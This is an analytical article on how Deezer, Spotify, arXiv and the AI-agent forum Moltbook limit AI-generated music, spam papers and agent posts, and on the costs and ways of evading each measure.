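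Excluding tracks from recommendations does little against fraud, since a bot doesn't need a recommendation to find a track. It mostly affects uploaders who hope for real listeners. Withholding royalties addresses fraud directly, but only if Deezer recognises the fake plays. Deezer would have to catch about 97% of them to make the $11 account unprofitable. If the bot played music for only three hours a day, it would earn $43 and Deezer would need to catch only 75% of its plays, but those plays would be much harder to tell from a keen listener's.

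Deezer's announcement doesn't give an error rate for the AI detector or explain how the company identifies fake plays. Even a very good detector would make many mistakes at this scale. If Deezer received 90,000 human-made tracks a day and the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, 450 a day would lose their recommendations, or more than 160,000 a year. Deezer could estimate the true error rate by running the detector on songs released before AI music generators became popular, as Visokay and colleagues did with old web pages. The company also licenses the detector to other companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

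Deezer's detector recognises music from the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio. Deezer says it can add other generators if it has examples of their output, and has made progress in detecting music from generators it has no examples from. But its measures cover only fully AI-generated tracks, so an uploader could try to avoid them by recording a human voice over an AI backing track.

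Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Even a very small share of AI music could produce the 57% figure. If every newcomer had 500 songs and one song in 600 was AI-generated, 57% of newcomers would have at least one.

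Deezer plans to let users hide AI music from their search results by the end of 2026. Other listeners' results won't change, and 41% of streaming users in the survey wanted to filter out such music. In July, Deezer also announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026).

Deezer can identify unplayed tracks without an AI detector. But deleting them also removes obscure recordings made by people, and a bot can keep a track from being deleted by playing it occasionally. Deleting tracks linked to fraud has another weakness. Somebody could buy fake plays for a rival's song to get it deleted, just as people could use bad links to get a rival's site penalized under Google's old rules. The rival would lose nothing if Deezer only refused to pay for the fake plays.

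### Spotify's threshold and its two large numbers

In 2024, Spotify stopped paying recording royalties for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. Like YouTube's minimum for earning money, the threshold requires no judgement of quality. At 0.4 cents a play, it costs a musician less than $4 a year per track, but a musician with 50 songs that each get 900 plays a year loses $180.

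The threshold also limits how thinly a fraudster can spread fake plays. The account that plays music around the clock produces just over a million plays a year. That is just enough for 1,000 tracks to qualify for royalties, but if the plays are spread over 10,000 tracks, each gets about 104 and earns nothing. The fraudster therefore has to concentrate the plays on fewer tracks, which makes them easier to notice.

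In September 2025, Spotify announced that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months. In October 2026, it said it had taken 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of recommendations. Holt (2026) points out in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that Spotify had not necessarily deleted these tracks. A track that Spotify no longer recommends can still get plays from search, direct links or bots. Unless Spotify also demonetises it, it can earn royalties once it has enough plays.

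The 75 million and 50 million figures measure different things, so they don't show a decline. Neither can be compared with Deezer's 42 million, which includes every fully AI-generated track it detected, whether or not it was spam.

Neither total measures how much money was at stake. At 0.4 cents a play, and ignoring any payment threshold, the 75 million tracks would have earned $3 million a year in royalties if they had averaged ten plays a year, and $300 million if they had averaged 1,000. To judge Spotify's measures, outsiders would need to know how many of the tracks had real listeners, how many uploaders appealed and how many decisions Spotify reversed.

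### Two papers a month

arXiv is a server where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check whether submissions meet its standards, and AI has made it much easier to write papers than to check them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced arXiv's response. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit at most two papers per calendar month, across all subjects.

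Monthly submissions to arXiv had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 two years later, and the latest month's papers led to almost 9,000 support requests. Moderators used to slow down people who submitted far more papers than anyone could plausibly write. AI has made that "practical limit" uncertain, so arXiv introduced the fixed cap as a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

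arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards. It objects to thin papers of narrow scope and to "salami papers", in which researchers cut one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up far too much of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can be delayed for days or weeks as a result.

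The cap followed several narrower rules. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author; previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May, it announced one-year bans for people who submitted "AI slop". Software can enforce the cap by counting, but moderators have to judge a paper to enforce such a ban.

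Rejected papers count towards the cap because moderators have to read them too, 闻乐 (2026) explains in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. If they didn't count, someone could keep sending in weak papers until two got through. But if a moderator wrongly rejects a good paper, its author also loses half of that month's allowance.

### A record month under the cap

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September.

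A cap per person doesn't limit how many people submit. Suppose that in one month 30,000 people submit one paper each, 3,000 submit two and 500 submit nine, for a total of 40,500. A cap of two each cuts the last group's papers from 4,500 to 1,000, which lowers the total to 37,000. If the first two groups then grow by a tenth, the total rises to 40,600.

The most prolific authors can also get around the cap, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026), who covers open-access publishing in astrophysics, expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit. A team of five could post ten papers a month without breaking the rule. A business that sells papers in bulk could likewise submit through its customers' accounts, though the endorsement rule makes new accounts harder to get.

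The record doesn't prove that the cap failed. Over the previous two years, submissions grew by an average of 2.8% a month, and that growth alone would have brought October's total to about 41,500. Without the cap, the total might have been higher than 42,152. One month is also too short to separate the cap's effect from seasonal changes, and some authors may not have heard of the rule until they reached the limit.

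arXiv introduced the cap partly to share its moderators' time more fairly. Better measures of success than the total number of submissions would therefore be how long a typical paper waits, what share of papers moderators reject and how many submissions come from the busiest accounts. If those accounts now submit fewer weak papers and everyone else waits two days instead of ten, the cap has helped even if the total keeps rising.

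The cap of two papers a month mainly burdens honest researchers who write a lot or who submit papers for a whole laboratory. Someone with three papers ready in October can post the third in November, but a researcher who finishes three every month will have a backlog of 12 after a year unless co-authors submit some of them. The cap may also encourage authors to publish a study as one paper instead of splitting it into several.

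Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the amount of science that can enter the record to the time its volunteers can spare. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may honestly get from a question to a result in days, she argues, and it is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. (She had Claude organise her complaints into a draft, which she then revised.)

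Even without the cap, moderators' time would limit how quickly papers appear. The longer queue would delay everyone, including a student with her first paper, whereas the cap mainly affects those who submit the most. Avasthi's objection is stronger as an argument against making the cap permanent. If arXiv found a reliable way to check papers faster, a fixed limit of two would hold back good research for no benefit.

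### A spam flood among AI agents

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit but meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. The agents post, comment and vote, and people usually set them up and give them instructions. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a flood of spam on 9 February, when agents published 57,113 posts. The platform later deleted 89% of them.

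The researchers downloaded the site's posts on 9 February and again on 16 February, and found that 57,093 posts, from all dates, had disappeared in between. About 87% of these contained words such as "mint" and "token" that the researchers associated with spam, mostly from schemes to create cryptocurrency tokens. The other 7,500 or so may have been other kinds of spam, or mistakes. The keywords could also match posts that weren't spam, because "token" also means a unit of text that a language model processes, which AI agents may well discuss.

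Moltbook also limited how often agents could post. Chen and colleagues mention this only in passing, but they do measure how the site changed:

| | 27 January to 6 February | 7 to 9 February | 10 to 16 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts left after deletions and spam filtering | 184,262 | 24,069 | 22,749 |
| Agents who wrote them | 32,644 | 6,178 | 6,926 |
| Median length in characters | 486 | 678 | 648 |
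| Average comments per post | 31.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Comments with a positive tone | 60% | 62% | 68% |

Spam made up only 1.9% of the posts from the last period. The remaining posts were longer than those at the start, and the comments were friendlier. The researchers suggest that casual and negative participants left first. But length and tone are weak measures of quality, since a language model can easily produce long, polite and empty text.

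Participation fell sharply, and more than half of the posts in the last period got no comments. Part of the drop may come from the timing of the download, because the newest posts had been up for only hours. But this probably doesn't explain most of it, because *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that most Moltbook posts stop receiving comments within a few hours.

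The study can't isolate the effect of the posting limits. Moltbook deleted tens of thousands of posts around the same time, and the novelty of the site was wearing off. Activity had begun to fall before the flood. The researchers list throttling by Moltbook as one possible reason for the low participation afterwards, along with reduced interest and changes elsewhere in the world of AI agents. They also had no similar site without limits for comparison. Moltbook could have run a much better test by first applying the limits to a random half of its accounts.

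The week after the flood looks unusually quiet compared with later data. Chen and colleagues counted between 3,600 and 4,400 posts on each full day of that week. By early October, there were about 10,000 a day, even though the number of active agents had fallen to less than a tenth of its launch peak. Moltbook may have relaxed its limits, or the remaining agents may have become more active. The two teams also filtered spam differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

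Posting limits were probably easy to evade on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 each on average. With a limit of ten posts per agent per day, the average operator could still publish 880 a day. Fifty-eight such operators could publish as many posts in a day as Moltbook deleted from 9 February. According to Wiz, the site had no way to stop people from registering agents in bulk, so one person with a script could have published that many alone.

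### What each limit has to detect

The measures differ in how much a platform needs to know to apply them:

| Measure | What the platform must detect | Who bears the cost | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations for AI music | Whether a track is fully AI-generated | Musicians who use AI openly, or whose work the detector mistakes for AI | Add a human voice |
| No royalties for faked plays | Whether a real person is listening | Musicians whose fans behave like bots | Make bots behave like fans |
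| Minimum number of plays | The number of plays | Little-known musicians | Concentrate fake plays on fewer tracks |
| Cap on papers per person | Who is submitting | Prolific researchers | Have co-authors submit |
| Limit on posts per agent | Which account is posting | Agents with a lot to post | Register more agents |

A rule based on counting works only if the platform counts the right thing. Spotify's 1,000-play threshold, for example, helps against fraud only if Spotify can also recognise fake plays, because otherwise a bot can push a track past it.

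Limits on volume similarly depend on how hard it is to get another account. A newcomer to arXiv has to persuade an established author to vouch for them, whereas anyone with a script could create more accounts on Moltbook, so a lower limit there would mainly have restricted honest operators with a single agent. Stricter identity checks would make evasion harder, but they would also shut out some honest people, such as an independent researcher who knows nobody in her field or a musician who wants to stay anonymous.
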